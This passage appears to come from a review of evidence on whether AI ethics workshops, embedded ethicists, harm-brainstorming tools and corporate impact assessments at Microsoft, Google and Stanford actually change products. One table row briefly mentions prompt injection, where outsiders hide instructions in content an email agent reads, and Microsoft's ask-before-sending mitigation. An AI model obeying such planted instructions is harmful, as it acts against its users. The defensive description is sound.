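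### Brainstorming in teams

All these tools serve one person at a time, while companies usually assess products in teams. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits, risks and mitigations of a fictional product. Six teams discussed a chatbot companion, and four discussed a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams had an AI assistant that gave hints on request, refined and grouped ideas, and found related incidents.

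| Product | Type of idea | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot companion | Risks | 80 | 96 |
| Chatbot companion | Mitigations | 54 | 78 |
| Kidney system | Risks | 42 | 46 |
| Kidney system | Mitigations | 29 | 59 |

For the chatbot, raters also judged the risks listed by the AI-assisted teams more plausible and more severe, and their mitigations more likely to work. For the kidney system, most quality scores were no better with AI, though raters judged the mitigations slightly more effective. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so they may not have recognised good medical ideas.

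Although the teams produced many ideas, the experiment had only one team for each combination of product, brainstorming method and AI use, so the chatbot result compares three teams with three others. One unusually able team could account for much of the gap.

In the same study, the chatbot teams with AI listed more risks but felt less anxious about being responsible for the product and more comfortable using it or recommending it to friends and family (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97 for teams without AI). They had also listed more than twice as many benefits, which may explain part of this. But some participants said the mitigations had reassured them, even though nobody had built any. In a company, an exercise that leaves people calmer about a product could make them less likely to delay it.

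### Choosing among product ideas

The easiest design change is to drop a bad idea before anyone has built it. In *Making the Right Thing*, Jung, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked 15 professionals in four teams to sort six product ideas for a fictional education company. Each person answered 15 questions about an idea's value, feasibility, cost and possible harms, and the team then placed the idea on a grid of risk and benefit.

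All four teams judged two ideas to be high-risk and low-benefit: a system that grades teachers and one that watches students for signs of cheating. They objected to the first largely because it could harm teachers, who would neither buy it nor use it. Participants also improved some ideas. One suggested that an essay-grading system could instead show teachers sample essays for comparison.

The agreement is encouraging, but these may have been easy cases, because the researchers drew on a database of AI incidents for their risky ideas. Rejecting the ideas also cost nobody any revenue. Most participants said they had no part in deciding on new products at work. The few who had a part said board members or investors often overrode the decision.

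Designers can also revise an idea while it is still a sketch. For *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) made cards that pair values such as autonomy with questions about potential harm. They first showed videos of the toolkit to 30 designers, who rated its usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 but their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57. The researchers then moved it into software that designers already use and watched 12 designers use it on an assigned brief for about 45 minutes each. One had planned a study app that suggested breaks when it detected stress. The card on autonomy prompted the designer to ask whether the student or the system should decide, and the designer restructured the whole concept.

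Designers who saw harm cards in the first ten minutes made an average of 3.26 substantial revisions, compared with 1.84 for the others. This is one of the few measurements of changes to a design rather than harms on a list. However, the designers could use the cards in any order, so those who turned to harms early may have been more willing to revise anyway, and they had more time left to do it. Whole-number counts from 12 or fewer people also cannot average 3.26 or 1.84, so either the researchers weighted the revisions in some way or the figures contain an error.

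### Whether a longer list makes a better product

None of these studies followed a real product to release, so the case for the tools depends on inferring that teams who notice more harms will build safer products.

The best argument for this inference is that developers can't design out a harm they haven't noticed. Stanford Medicine's *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI* describes an algorithm from Duke University Hospital meant to identify children at risk of sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. It took longer to flag Latino children than white children because it had learned from records in which doctors had diagnosed Latino children later. A team that assumed those records were accurate would see nothing to fix, however much time and money it had. For such a team, adding one more harm to the list could matter more than any later step.

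But an extra harm is worth much less when it is added to a long, unranked list. Farsight's full diagram starts with six uses and five affected groups for each, which makes at least 30 harms. Its output for the toxicity classifier included both moderators getting frustrated with the classifier and police arresting innocent people. A team with time for four changes has to choose between such harms, and Farsight leaves the user to rate their severity. Specialists probably would not make the choice much easier, since they barely agreed on severity themselves (kappa of 0.09).

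Developers who use a tool may also do less of the thinking that the exercise was supposed to encourage. The evidence on this is mixed. Farsight's users listed more harms after they stopped using the tool, which suggests that they had learned something. In the brainstorming study, fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, and teams preferred to come up with their own first. But one participant noticed that people became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, as it usually is before a launch. Govers and colleagues also observed that the risks the AI listed were mostly about what the model could do, while people thought more about long-term effects on society. A team that leaves the list to the AI may therefore miss some long-term harms.

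The clearest case in which noticing harms doesn't change what developers build is when nobody is responsible for acting on them. Mildred Cho, a bioethics researcher at Stanford, interviewed dozens of developers of health care AI and expected many to be unaware of the risks. Most could already name quite a few possible harms, so a better tool for listing them would do little to help. When Cho asked what should be done about the harms, the developers tended to say it was up to their bosses, their companies, the hospitals or the doctors.

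Cho has since tried a two-hour training session with five groups of four developers, who planned a hypothetical tool for predicting diabetes. When Cho described it as a research tool, they talked mostly about data and models. When it was for a large health care system, they began to mention doctors and nurses. They started to talk about patients only when it was for their own health care system. This suggests that people notice different harms when they imagine being affected themselves, and that a trainer can prompt them to do this without any software. Cho hopes to repeat the exercise in a workplace, with software that the developers are actually building.

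## Facilitated workshops and ethicists who work alongside engineers

Google has run workplace sessions like the one Cho hopes to hold, with teams discussing products they were building. Its Moral Imagination programme held more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants between 2019 and 2025, according to *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026).

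An earlier paper on the programme, *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023), explains why the programme works with whole teams. Teams at large technology companies decide a lot about what to build before executives see a proposal, whereas review boards mostly step in later. Training engineers one at a time isn't enough, because an engineer who comes back worried still has to persuade everyone else. A team workshop includes the people who might notice a harm and at least some of those who could agree to a change.

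### A workshop from start to finish

A team lead, product manager or other team member first requests a workshop. A facilitator meets this person to learn about the project and agree on the workshop's purpose. The facilitators then write a "technomoral scenario", a story about the team's technology five or ten years in the future that ends on a cliffhanger. For the supermarket's meal assistant, the assistant might plan most customers' meals by then, and the story could end just as a health insurer offers to buy the records of what they eat.

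The workshop takes one or two days. Participants first say what they value about their work and what good they expect it to do. They then read the scenario and play people with a stake in the product, such as users, regulators or someone trying to misuse it. The engineer who built the meal planner might have to argue as a customer with diabetes whose insurance has just become more expensive. The exercise is meant to show engineers how much they usually overlook about the product.

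In the discussion that follows, facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the product affects, what the team is responsible for and what it is unsure about. They introduce ideas such as fairness and autonomy in plain language because they have found that words like "deontology" put engineers off. The team can also question the project itself, including whether it is solving the right problem and whether to drop some of its aims.

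Finally, the team writes "responsibility objectives", which commit it to particular investigations, design changes or reviews. Facilitators encourage teams to add these to their existing planning documents, such as the list of objectives and key results (OKRs), which sets a team's goals and how it will measure progress, or the product requirements document, which describes what the team will build. The supermarket's team might add a requirement that the assistant ask about allergies before it suggests a first recipe.

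### What became of the commitments

The facilitators' main finding was that when teams wrote concrete commitments into their OKRs or product requirements, there was evidence that they kept paying attention to those commitments in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion typically had little visible effect afterward.

This fits what practitioners told Madaio and colleagues about how easily teams drop work outside the official process. But teams review their OKRs regularly, so almost anything on the list will get continued attention, whether or not anyone acts on it. The finding suggests that teams accepted some proposals into their plans, but it doesn't show how many they carried out.

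It is also unclear whether writing the commitments down caused the attention. Teams that agree on concrete commitments may have been keener from the start, or further from a deadline. Lange and colleagues don't say how many workshops ended each way, so readers can't tell how common the better outcome was.

Even a commitment that makes it into the plan can be dropped when the plan changes. One team had drafted objectives for a product feature aimed at business customers when an unexpected corporate restructuring changed the project's scope. The objectives no longer fit the project, and the team eventually shelved them. However, the facilitators had also encouraged the team to make a presentation for the whole company and an internal website for discussion. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and people continued to discuss the ethics of the product area on the website.

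Lange and colleagues describe the workshop's effect in this case as resilient, which seems generous, because the team kept the means of talking about harms but lost the commitments, the part most likely to change the product. The presentation may have led another team to build something differently, but they don't mention one that did.

### Deadlines, managers and lawyers

Lange and colleagues list 24 "failure modes", ways a workshop can lose its participants' engagement. They drew these from facilitators' notes, workshop materials, interviews and the first author's observation of ten workshops. Some are mistakes by the facilitators. In one workshop, the lead facilitator misdescribed the team's system architecture, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a more technical colleague admitted the error and explained why the ethical point still held. Others have more to do with how companies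 make decisions, and a better facilitator may not be able to fix them.

One of these is deadline pressure. Teams approaching a major launch tended to postpone taking part when it mattered most, unless a team member pointed out the consequences of an ethical failure.

Hierarchy is another. In one workshop, a senior manager took over the conversation early and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions already made. The manager even posted thoughts to the shared chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. The junior engineers said very little. The facilitators responded by collecting written answers before anyone spoke and inviting junior members to contribute by name, and by the afternoon these engineers were raising concerns that challenged the manager's earlier points. (In other workshops, calling on quiet people produced only reluctant, minimal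 answers.)

This episode is good evidence that a facilitator can bring out concerns that a team's hierarchy would otherwise keep hidden. It doesn't show whether the manager changed any decisions, and the manager's authority presumably stayed the same after the workshop.

Participants also passed responsibility to others, with remarks such as "that's a policy decision" or "legal would need to weigh in". Cho heard similar remarks from developers of health care AI. The recommended response is to steer the team back to what it can influence, which can work well. For example, the engineers behind the meal assistant can't decide whether the supermarket sells customers' eating records to an insurer, but they may be able to decide whether the assistant stores those records. Sometimes, though, the decision does belong to someone else, who isn't in the workshop.

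Teams that worked well together sometimes agreed too quickly, because disagreeing was socially or professionally risky. Groups of 20 or more tended to make more superficial commitments than groups of the recommended size of eight to 16.

All these problems arose in teams that had volunteered, so they would probably be worse in a company that made the workshops compulsory. The evidence has other serious limits. The people who developed and ran the programme also wrote the paper, and acknowledge they can't rule out self-serving bias. They followed up with teams where they could, but not systematically. In 2023, Lange and colleagues said they were researching whether the method works, but the 2026 paper still reports no formal evaluation of outcomes. It fairly describes the failure modes as "practitioner hypotheses".

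### Questioning decisions as researchers make them

A workshop lasts two days at most, and engineers make most of their decisions after the facilitator has left. In socio-technical integration research (STIR), a social scientist or humanities scholar instead spends weeks or months in a laboratory, asking researchers about their decisions as they make them.

Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham set out the reasoning in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006). When funders decide what research to support, it is often too early to know what a technology will do. By the time regulators act, the technology is often hard to change. Research and development lie between the two, in what they call the "midstream", where people still have choices and know more about their consequences. They accept that making researchers more aware of their choices may not lead to clear changes in practice, and say that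 such changes aren't the immediate objective.

Erik Fisher had tried the approach in a nanotechnology laboratory at the University of Colorado, and described the results in a talk, *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008). One researcher wanted to grow carbon nanotubes, which are microscopic tubes of carbon, inside a fibre. This required a catalyst, a substance that helps the tubes form. Fisher used a protocol that breaks a decision into four parts:

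| Part of the decision | What it covers | The nanotube experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunity | How the researcher frames the problem | Can nanotubes grow inside a fibre? |
| Considerations | What limits or favours a choice | The fibre's size and properties, the procedure, and no known application |
| Alternatives | Which options the researcher can see | At first only ferrocene, then perhaps ferrofluid |
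| Outcomes | What the researcher does and what results | Failure with ferrocene, success with ferrofluid |

The researcher switched the catalyst from ferrocene, an iron compound that the laboratory found messy to work with, to ferrofluid, a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles. The researcher also changed the experimental setup and waste disposal, and wrote safety rules. A 2007 doctoral dissertation, which Fisher cites as a later outcome, reports growing nanotubes with ferrofluid inside quartz tubes and fibres as small as 50 micrometres.

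This case offers more evidence than the workshop studies because somebody documented a decision, the alternative and what the laboratory then did. But the new catalyst also rescued a failed experiment, so the researcher had a good reason to switch regardless of safety. The case therefore can't show whether a researcher would accept a safer method that worked less well. Also, only one researcher changed safety practices, although Fisher reports greater awareness in three.

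### Which studies had a comparison group

In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) studied eight doctoral students in molecular biology over 12-week periods at two universities, one in the Netherlands and one in Arizona. Schuurbiers regularly questioned four of them about their work. The other four served as controls and gave interviews only at the beginning and end.

These controls have two limitations. Their interviews could show whether people's answers changed without regular questioning, but not whether they worked differently. The controls also belonged to the same research groups as the students whom Schuurbiers questioned, so they could have picked up the same ideas in conversation.

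The clearest change in behaviour came after a talk to one research group. Schuurbiers pointed out that some members wore one glove over another to keep a harmful chemical off their skin, but then opened cupboards with the outer glove still on. This set off a heated debate about safety rules, including the one on lab coats, which hardly anyone followed. A few days later, several people were wearing lab coats again. One of them had long meant to but expected disapproving looks, and started only after seeing a colleague wear one.

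The change may have prevented some accidents, but it meant following an existing rule and didn't alter the research. The conversations also covered larger questions, such as how society should choose which research to fund. For these questions, Schuurbiers values the reflection itself more than any directly observable change in practice.

Fisher later led a much larger project, which Fisher and Guston (2012) describe in *STIR*. Ten doctoral students each studied two similar laboratories in different places, for 20 studies in all. The pairs allow comparisons between places, but a student visited both laboratories in each pair, so neither shows what would have happened without a visitor.

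Researchers repeatedly began by denying that they made any decisions. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director said. Later in the same study, a participant said after completing the protocol, "I guess this really is a decision!" This may be the method's most useful effect for product teams, because people can't reconsider a choice they haven't noticed making. The developers of the meal assistant may have taken its recipes from a particular website only because the data were already available. Asking them what else they could have used might lead them to a source that lists allergens.

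### An ethicist inside a company

Companies limit such questioning in ways that universities may not. In the study *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012), one of its three authors interviewed five researchers at DSM, a Dutch health, nutrition and materials company, who were developing a microbiological process to replace a petrochemical one. Each researcher had an initial interview, ten weekly conversations about their decisions and a final interview. The study had no comparison group. It added economic questions to the protocol because technical and social questions alone didn't cover how a company makes decisions.

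At first, four of the five saw the conversations as something extra on top of their work. By the end, all five called them part of the job. The changes in practice were mostly in communication. DSM's business department had stopped one researcher, a geneticist, from presenting results at a conference. The geneticist had wanted to present them for scientific reasons, but later got permission after arguing that the process was greener and that the company needed to convince the market of this. The interviewer had also spoken to the executives concerned, so the new argument may not have been the only reason they agreed. Another researcher organised a symposium on communicating results, including results on sustainability. None of the main changes in the study altered the microbe or the production process.

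Work in industry continued, and Lange and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Flipse and van de Loo as evidence that shorter engagements can also produce observable changes if they use a suitable framework. The Moral Imagination programme brings similar structured questioning to software and AI teams. Its designers chose workshops partly because they thought a long stay with one team might be impractical in a company. As a result, the facilitators see far fewer decisions. A visitor who stayed with an AI team for 12 weeks could observe what the team did with its commitments, and the workshops don't provide that evidence.

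### The dispute over co-optation

Workshop facilitators and visiting ethicists both depend on the goodwill of the people whose work they hope to change. Moral Imagination facilitators therefore present ethics as a way for a team to achieve its goals well, rather than as a constraint. Flipse and colleagues write that a visiting scholar remains a guest, and that more criticism than researchers and managers will tolerate could damage the relationship. They also propose tying social and ethical aspects to a company's key performance indicators, the measures it uses to judge its projects, but warn against letting the method become merely a public relations tool.

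Critics think this kind of cooperation involves too much compromise. Lange and colleagues trace the concern to scholars of responsible innovation, among them Michiel van Oudheusden. The risk is co-optation, in which a company adopts an ethics exercise without changing the main direction of its technology. The exercise may then even do harm. If facilitators win a team's trust by endorsing its goals, that trust can make the goals look legitimate, much as mitigations that had not been built reassured some participants in the brainstorming study by Govers and colleagues.

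The meal assistant illustrates where the limit might lie. A facilitator who says that ethics is good for the product can easily win support for a question about allergies, because harming customers would also hurt the business. That argument is much harder to use if the assistant makes money by getting people to buy more food than they will eat. Writing commitments into the product requirements has a similar drawback. The requirements describe something the company is going to build, so they have an obvious place for an allergy check but not for the conclusion that the company should build something else.

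Lange and colleagues offer several replies to this objection. Teams choose to take part, so they don't see the workshop as imposed on them. The facilitators ask questions and leave the judgement to the team, which can question whether to pursue the project at all. They try to establish credibility before they challenge people's assumptions, which one of them called "earning the right to push back". They also structure the discussion so that junior members can disagree with senior ones.

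The first reply is weak because, although choosing to take part may make a team more open, a team that doesn't want its product questioned can stay away. The point about leaving the judgement to the team is stronger. Early in a project, a team with real autonomy can drop or redirect its own idea, and it may be more willing to do so if it reached that conclusion itself. A facilitator who arrived as a critic might never have got the conversation started.

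In one workshop, a product team in the middle of a major technical change complained that the exercises felt like a rigid checklist. The facilitators abandoned their plan and asked which technical challenge worried the team most. This raised a harder question than the planned exercises had, about a conflict the team had been avoiding between scaling up the system and treating people fairly. The team then revised its commitments for the next development cycle. But none of the paper's five episodes ends with a team changing what it shipped or giving up a product. One documented case of either would answer the critics better than any feature of the workshop's design.

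Lange and colleagues concede that facilitators work for the same company as the participants, and that no workshop can settle a conflict between commercial pressure and social values. They also accept that turning ethical commitments into manageable tasks risks making those commitments less demanding. They conclude that winning a team's trust is necessary for responsible innovation but not sufficient. Their evidence doesn't establish that trust is necessary, since an executive or a regulator can stop a release without convincing any engineers. Trust matters more for the many small choices that executives and regulators never hear about, such as which catalyst to use or which data to store.

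To influence the larger choices, ethicists would have to question more senior people. Flipse and colleagues report the sociologist Brian Wynne's suggestion that such work should reach higher levels of an institution, and they see their own study, of researchers who mostly direct laboratory work, as a step in that direction. An ethicist who questioned executives would be closer to the decision about whether to build a product at all, but those executives would also decide whether to invite the ethicist back.

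## Impact assessments and ethics reviews inside companies and laboratories

A company can require its teams to write impact assessments, whereas a workshop facilitator has to wait for a team to ask for help. The company can also give someone outside the team the power to reject what the team wants to build. Microsoft has published its assessment form and several reports on the reviews that follow, so outsiders can trace the process from the first question to some of the final decisions.

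### Filling in Microsoft's form

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) has five sections. If Microsoft were building the supermarket's meal assistant, the team would first describe it in plain language and list its features, planned release dates, and the countries and languages it would serve. The team would then list the "intended uses", such as planning dinner from leftovers, and complete the second section separately for each use.

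In that section, the team lists everyone a use affects, with the possible benefits and harms for each. It considers which demographic groups might get worse service, lose out on things like jobs or housing, or be harmed by stereotypes. It also picks one of five descriptions of how people will oversee the system, ranging from staff who only fix faults after an alert to a person who approves every output. For the meal assistant, the team would have to decide whether it may order ingredients without asking the customer, a question that may not have come up before.

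The third section covers failures, misuse, and uses that the team hasn't designed or tested the system for. In the fourth, the team defines what data the system needs and judges whether existing datasets are good enough. Here an engineer could ask for better data, which helped more than a reminder did in the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues.

Finally, the team lists all the harms in one table and adds its "initial ideas" for mitigating them. Some of these harms fall under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI development. The Standard sets goals, such as similar quality of service for different groups, and a team must meet the requirements of every goal that applies to its system. If a harm remains unmitigated, the team only has to discuss it with colleagues and potential reviewers. The table has no column for who accepted or rejected an idea or whether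 the team built it.

The sign-off doesn't fill this gap, because a reviewer could honestly sign a complete and collaborative assessment of a dangerous product. Reviewers confirm that people with different expertise worked on the document, and at a minimum the project's own manager checks that it is complete. The rules on timing are stricter. Teams must get their organisation's required approvals before they begin development, and must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before each new release stage.

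### Who can say no

On the form, the team must say whether use or misuse of the system could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. If any of these applies, the product is a "Sensitive Use" and staff must report it to Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI. The meal assistant would qualify because it could lead to a fatal allergic reaction.

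Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) describes the next steps. Specialists read the impact assessment, question the team and take novel or especially high-impact cases to a panel with members from fields such as engineering, human rights and law. They then issue requirements that the project must meet before it can move forward, and they can also decline it.

Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page that describes an earlier version of the procedure, gives the example of a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up check-in at prisons, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee reported the request, and a working group decided on each purpose separately.

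The group refused to support the traffic stops because the technology and safeguards weren't mature enough to deal with the consequences of a wrong match. The agency dropped that idea. The group allowed a proof of concept for the two prison uses, provided that people kept control of the system, staff received training and the customer came back to Microsoft before going further.

This is a major design change, since Microsoft didn't build something a customer had asked for. *Governing AI* also reports that Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. The two accounts may describe the same refusal. In both, the reviewers refused a customer's project. Refusing one of Microsoft's own major products would have been a harder test of their authority.

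### How many cases Microsoft reviewed and what changed

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 450 Sensitive Use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and over 1,900 since 2019. Microsoft handled almost 150 in the 11 months to May 2023, so the monthly rate nearly tripled between the two periods. In the latest year, the company also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a broader pre-release procedure.

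Microsoft breaks down the 450 cases by technology and type of customer. Nearly 30% were custom systems for customers, and more than 30% involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy. Microsoft doesn't break the cases down by outcome, so readers can't work out what share reviewers changed, restricted or refused. For outcomes, they have to rely on case studies in the 2026 report, the 2024 and 2025 editions of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, and *Governing AI*.

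| Product | Risk | What Microsoft built | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars | Outsiders hide instructions in content the agent reads | It asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission | Microsoft, 2026 |
| Copilot Health, which answers health questions | Answers rest on poor sources or too little information | It favours credible sources and asks follow-up questions | Microsoft, 2026 |
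| Copilot Voice, a spoken assistant | It imitates a real person's voice | It blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Smart Impression, which drafts summaries of radiology reports | Summaries don't match the findings | It is off by default, and a radiologist must approve each draft | Microsoft, 2025 |
| Copilot for Security, which helps analysts investigate attacks | Analysts see offensive or malicious material unexpectedly | It shows such material when an analyst asks for it | Microsoft, 2024 |
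| Custom Neural Voice, which copies a speaker's voice | Customers impersonate people | Microsoft limits who can use it and for what, and requires the speaker's consent | Microsoft, 2023 |

All six products went through a Sensitive Use review, and all six changes are specific enough for an outsider to look for in the product, unlike the results of the workshop studies. But in most cases Microsoft doesn't say what the team had planned before the review. Having an email agent ask before it sends is a fairly obvious idea, and the engineers may have thought of it without the review.

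The link is clearest for Smart Impression, where Microsoft says the team added the safeguards to meet the reviewers' requirements. By the end of a public preview, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft presents these figures as a success, and they do suggest that the tool saves time. They are weaker evidence that it is safe, because a radiologist who trusts the tool too much would also accept most of its drafts.

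The best measurement of a mitigation comes from Copilot Studio, a service for building chatbots. Its team wrote in the impact assessment that chatbots might give answers their sources didn't support. After engineers changed the model's instructions, the share of relevant questions that passed the company's test rose from 88.6% to 95.7%, so failures fell by more than half. But the change also led the chatbots to answer more questions, an improvement Microsoft would have wanted with or without an impact assessment, just as the nanotube researcher would have wanted a catalyst that worked.

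### What Microsoft's figures leave out

A count of submissions measures how busy the reviewers were. The 2026 report describes the 2,500 generative AI cases both as reviews that Microsoft conducted and as cases that teams submitted for guidance, so a single case could be anything from a short exchange to months of consultation.

The count also can't include projects that nobody reported. A team close to launch has a reason to read "significant injury" narrowly, and that reason gets stronger as reviewers gain power. Microsoft has tried to make the sorting depend less on judgement. In the broader procedure for generative AI, staff now answer a few factual questions, software assigns the requirements that apply, and new quality checks are meant to catch mistakes. This may help, because factual answers are harder to distort than opinions, but Microsoft doesn't say how many wrongly sorted cases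 the checks have found.

Most importantly, Microsoft chooses which cases to describe. *Governing AI* says that the company has declined some projects after review, but not how many. Without revealing product secrets, Microsoft could publish the numbers of requirements that reviewers issued, teams met and executives waived. Readers could then estimate the accepted and shipped shares in the formula.

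### A form for industry researchers

Corporate researchers often make choices before a product team exists to fill in a form, and their results can reach products quickly. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 of them at different companies for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, asking how they deal with possible harms. Four things influenced whether they did so at all: their relationship with product teams, a culture that puts innovation and speed first, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and a lack of support for assessing it.

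The 25 researchers then helped design a template, along with 16 people with experience in developing or reviewing impact assessments or in responsible computing more broadly. A good template can provide some of the missing support and perhaps correct some of the misconceptions, but it can't do much about time pressure or whether product teams listen to researchers, which probably matter more for what the company ships.

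Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the template for a week. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan call this a study of effectiveness, but they recruited the interns to learn how usable and useful the template was, which falls short of effectiveness as Berman and colleagues use the term. The trial wasn't set up to measure design decisions. A week would also be too short to see many of them, and interns seldom have the authority to make them.

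### A human rights assessment traced into a product

A company can also pay outsiders to write the assessment. In 2019, Google was developing a service to help media companies find celebrities in their films and programmes, and hired BSR, a non-profit that advises businesses, to assess it. BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) lists the recommendations and Google's planned responses. Google later launched the service, according to the technology news site 9to5Google.

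| Recommendation | Google's response | Source for the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the content that customers may analyse | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use | Stated intention, in BSR |
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | Include only people whose main profession involves seeking public media attention | Stated intention, in BSR |
| Let celebrities opt out | Remove them from the database on request | Stated intention, in BSR; option reported at launch by 9to5Google |
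| Decide who may buy the service | Accept only media, entertainment and sports companies that declare a permitted use | Stated intention, in BSR |
| Talk to customers regularly about real uses and possible misuse | None recorded | None |
| Give customers guidance and training | None recorded | None |

Only the opt-out has a source that describes the launched service. The other three responses are intentions, though fairly precise ones. 9to5Google also reported that customers couldn't add people to the list of celebrities. BSR didn't list this restriction among its recommendations, but it may be the most important safeguard because it stops customers from using the service to search for private people.

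Google said at the launch that BSR's input had played "an essential role" in shaping what the service could do. That is plausible, since BSR worked with the product team during development, when the design was still easy to change. But the plan BSR assessed already described a narrow service, aimed at media companies and using a database of images licensed by Google. BSR probably narrowed it further, but no earlier design is public that would show by how much.

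BSR made the two recommendations that have no recorded response because Google can't see much of what customers do with the service, and so can't easily tell whether they keep to its terms. Both recommendations would have required continuing work after each sale. Google announced restrictions on customers, but didn't announce these ways of checking whether customers obeyed them.

BSR concluded that the service had a "lower human rights risk profile", and in a separate summary, *Google’s Human Rights by Design*, called it "significantly lower". Both are judgements rather than measurements. Google paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR didn't examine how accurately the service performed, which Google reviewed separately. BSR also warned that a customer Google turned away might buy the same capability from a less careful provider. In that case Google would have changed its product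 without reducing the harm.

### Two ways to question researchers

Two procedures introduced in 2020 required AI researchers to write about the social risks of their work, but at different times and with different things at stake.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told authors to include a section in their papers on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. Authors had normally finished the research by the time they submitted, so the conference could refuse to publish a paper but couldn't change earlier decisions, such as which dataset to use.

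Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan report in their review of earlier research that Ashurst and colleagues read the 2020 statements and found that authors struggled with the task. The quality of their reflections and mitigations was "spotty at best". Other researchers questioned whether authors had thought much beyond meeting the requirement. In 2021, NeurIPS relaxed the requirement and moved the question about negative impact into a general checklist for papers.

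These findings cover what authors wrote, not whether the statements changed any research. A statement written at the end of one project might still influence the next, if its authors remember how hard it was to defend their choices, but an analysis of the statements alone couldn't detect this.

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place before research begins. It started with an AI grant programme at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, and commit to ways of mitigating them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines comments and may ask for further discussion and revision. Researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the review.

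The Stanford panel fills a gap in the usual ethics review. The boards that approve research on human subjects look at risks to the people taking part in a study. They purposely leave out risks the findings might later pose to everyone else, and US rules often require them to. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse of the results, and who was represented in the datasets.

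After the first year, the organisers surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the process. According to Stanford CASBS's *Ethics Society Review*, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to submit future projects (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%). These intervals are consistent with 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence.

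Here, "changed" means that researchers said they were influenced. The percentage doesn't distinguish between changes such as a new dataset and an extra paragraph about risks. Researchers who may apply for the same grants again also have some reason to answer favorably. A stronger test would have independent readers compare the original and revised proposals without knowing which was which, and later check whether the researchers had carried out the revisions.

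The Stanford Daily gives a higher figure, 67%, for the 16 grants that the panel asked to discuss further. No whole number out of 16 rounds to 67%, so the percentage must be based on a different count, perhaps of the people who answered. Discussion with the panel may well have led to more changes, but the panel presumably chose the proposals with the most obvious problems, which also had the most to change.

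Stanford's procedure probably changed more research than the NeurIPS statements did, but the numbers don't establish this, because one set of researchers judged the quality of a text and the other asked people about their projects. Stanford's review also takes more work to run. Stanford HAI's *Response NSF RFI Research Ethics* (2024), a submission to the US National Science Foundation, describes how the organisers had changed the process since 2020, including how they dealt with administrative challenges.

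### Timing and the power to refuse

These cases suggest that an assessment is most likely to change a design if the team writes it before settling the main choices and if someone who reads it can withhold approval. Changes take less work early on, and the team is more likely to accept them when a reviewer has that power. If a reviewer can block a launch two weeks away, a product manager who would otherwise turn down an allergy check has to weigh the work of adding it against not launching.

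The police case fits well because Microsoft decided before it built anything and could refuse. Google's celebrity service also fits, although BSR could only advise. According to Google's *AI Principles review process*, the company's own reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, and a council of senior executives decides if several products might be affected. The NeurIPS statements did not come early and had no power over the research itself, and there is no record of a project they changed.

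Two Microsoft cases don't fit this pattern. In one, an academic study found that speech recognition technology made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. According to *Governing AI*, this led Microsoft to consult a sociolinguist, collect more varied speech data and later write the lessons into its Standard. The academics worked outside the company, studied technology already in use and had no power to approve or refuse anything, but publishing their results may have put enough pressure on Microsoft to act. Microsoft doesn't say how far the gap has closed.

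In the other case, business customers asked to be able to turn off web searches in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, without turning off other features. Microsoft added the setting in November 2024, after it had released the product, according to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Customers can stop paying for a product, even though they can't veto its release. People who are harmed by a system but aren't its customers, such as someone misidentified by a police camera, don't have that option.

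Even a review that happens early and can refuse proposals doesn't always change what researchers design. Stanford's review met both conditions, but about four in ten researchers reported that it had no influence on their design. This isn't necessarily a failure, since some of their proposals may have needed no changes. Google's lack of a recorded response to two of BSR's recommendations is harder to excuse.

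It is also hard to tell from the published cases whether early timing or the power to refuse matters more, because the two usually occur together. Google's Moral Imagination workshops are a partial exception. They can take place early in a project, but the facilitators have no veto, and none of the episodes they describe ends with a changed product on the market. This suggests that the power to refuse matters more, but the evidence is weak because Microsoft had an incentive to publish the cases in which its reviewers succeeded.

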